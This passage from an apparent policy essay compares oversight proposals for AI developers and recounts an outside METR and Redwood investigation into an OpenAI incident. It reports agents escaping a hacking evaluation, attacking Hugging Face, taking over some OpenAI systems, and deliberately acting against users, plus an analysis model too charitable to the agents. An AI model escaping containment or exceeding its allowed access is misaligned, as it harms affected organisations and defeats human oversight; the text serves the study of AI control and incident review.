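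Several proposals aim to provide such a reviewer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to this. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors.

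At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Developers can also give an internal team the power to stop a release, without waiting for anyone else.

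| Proposal | Shared cause it could remove | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team that can stop a release | The executive who promised a launch date also judges the test results | The same employer, budget and assumptions |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The evaluators' careers depend on the launch | The developer controls what they see |
| Annual audits in Illinois | The developer decides whether to have an outside review | Weaknesses that appear and disappear between audits |
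| Auditor registry in California | Unqualified or financially dependent auditors, if the entry rules exclude them | Auditors who all use the same methods |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Managers control what the board hears, if the auditor reports to the board | The company can stop complying |

A veto is useful only if its holder sees a reason to use it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the hacking evaluation didn't need to stop, and more authority wouldn't have changed that judgment. A veto could help a great deal when staff see the danger but fear the consequences of speaking up. One way to tell whether a company's veto is real is to check how often people have used it and what happened to their careers afterward. The aircraft carrier where a sailor was publicly commended for reporting a lost tool would pass this test.

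Embedded evaluators would be present before an accident. In late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet. An embedded evaluator with the right to take such a warning to senior managers might have made a difference, but only with access to research runs as well as models awaiting release. However, evaluators who work inside a company for years make friends there, learn to see its problems as its staff do, and may come to think that a familiar risk is acceptable. Rotating them would limit this, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company's systems work.

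Using the same evaluators across the industry could create a common cause of failure. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This gives METR a view that no single developer has, but if it overlooked some kind of danger, all five could have the same gap and each could cite METR's approval. The break-ins during Irregular's tests similarly spread through several companies. A registry with many auditors would reduce this risk only if the auditors used different methods.

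How an audit works matters as much as how often it happens. In OpenAI's hacking evaluation, about eight weeks passed between the first escape that staff noticed and the end of the run. An inspector who visited on a random day of the year would have had about a 15% chance of arriving during that period. An auditor who read the whole year's records could have found the problem whenever the audit took place, but perhaps months too late to prevent the attack. Annual audits are better suited to slow problems, such as an understaffed monitoring team or a rule that nobody follows.

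If developers can pick any auditor from a registry, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The state could remove that incentive by assigning auditors.

The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and the pledges and the accord were only weeks old in early October 2026, so nobody can yet judge them by results. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better test of what outsiders can find when a developer gives them access.

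### Six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026, METR called for outside researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation.

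Wijk and colleagues were two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. Their access fell well short of what METR had said investigators need.

| What METR says investigators need | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, which OpenAI had locked away |
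| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not part of the investigation |
| To judge whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI first gave the outside reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check for themselves how complete the records were, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

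They also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked. The clearest benefit of the exercise is that people with no stake in that explanation examined the same events and corrected it.

OpenAI chose the dates, however, and limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. This left out the agents' earlier escapes in May and their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions about the models and the attack. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the benchmark contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes. But the agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had investigated and planned to repair them. The investigation could therefore test OpenAI's account of its agents, but not its account of its own safeguards and response.

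OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. To protect themselves, they agreed on wording that showed readers where something was missing, and stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the redactions didn't reverse a finding, but they can't check all the evidence.

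METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. This is a weaker financial tie than a fee, though it made the work depend on OpenAI for access to the models.

Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, for much of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and three people couldn't have read them in six days. The model was too charitable to the agents, and it also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

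This is a new form of the oracle problem. The investigators were independent of OpenAI, but they relied on an OpenAI model to choose which passages they saw. Using another company's model would have removed part of this dependence, but would probably have required OpenAI to share confidential records with a competitor. A simpler check would be to hide invented transcripts of known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the model reported.

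METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that this pressure affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI's openness and call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

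The investigation by Wijk and colleagues set a good precedent for access to records but a poor one for who controls the questions. Japan's parliamentary commission got its authority from parliament, not from the company it was investigating, and it could examine the regulator as well as the plant. But it took 16 months after the accident to report, whereas Wijk and colleagues published about six weeks after the attack. A developer that is still running similar models needs findings quickly, but only an investigator who doesn't depend on being invited back can ask freely about the managers. A legal right of access would provide that freedom, but an investigator could still share the company's assumptions, as Japan's regulators had done.
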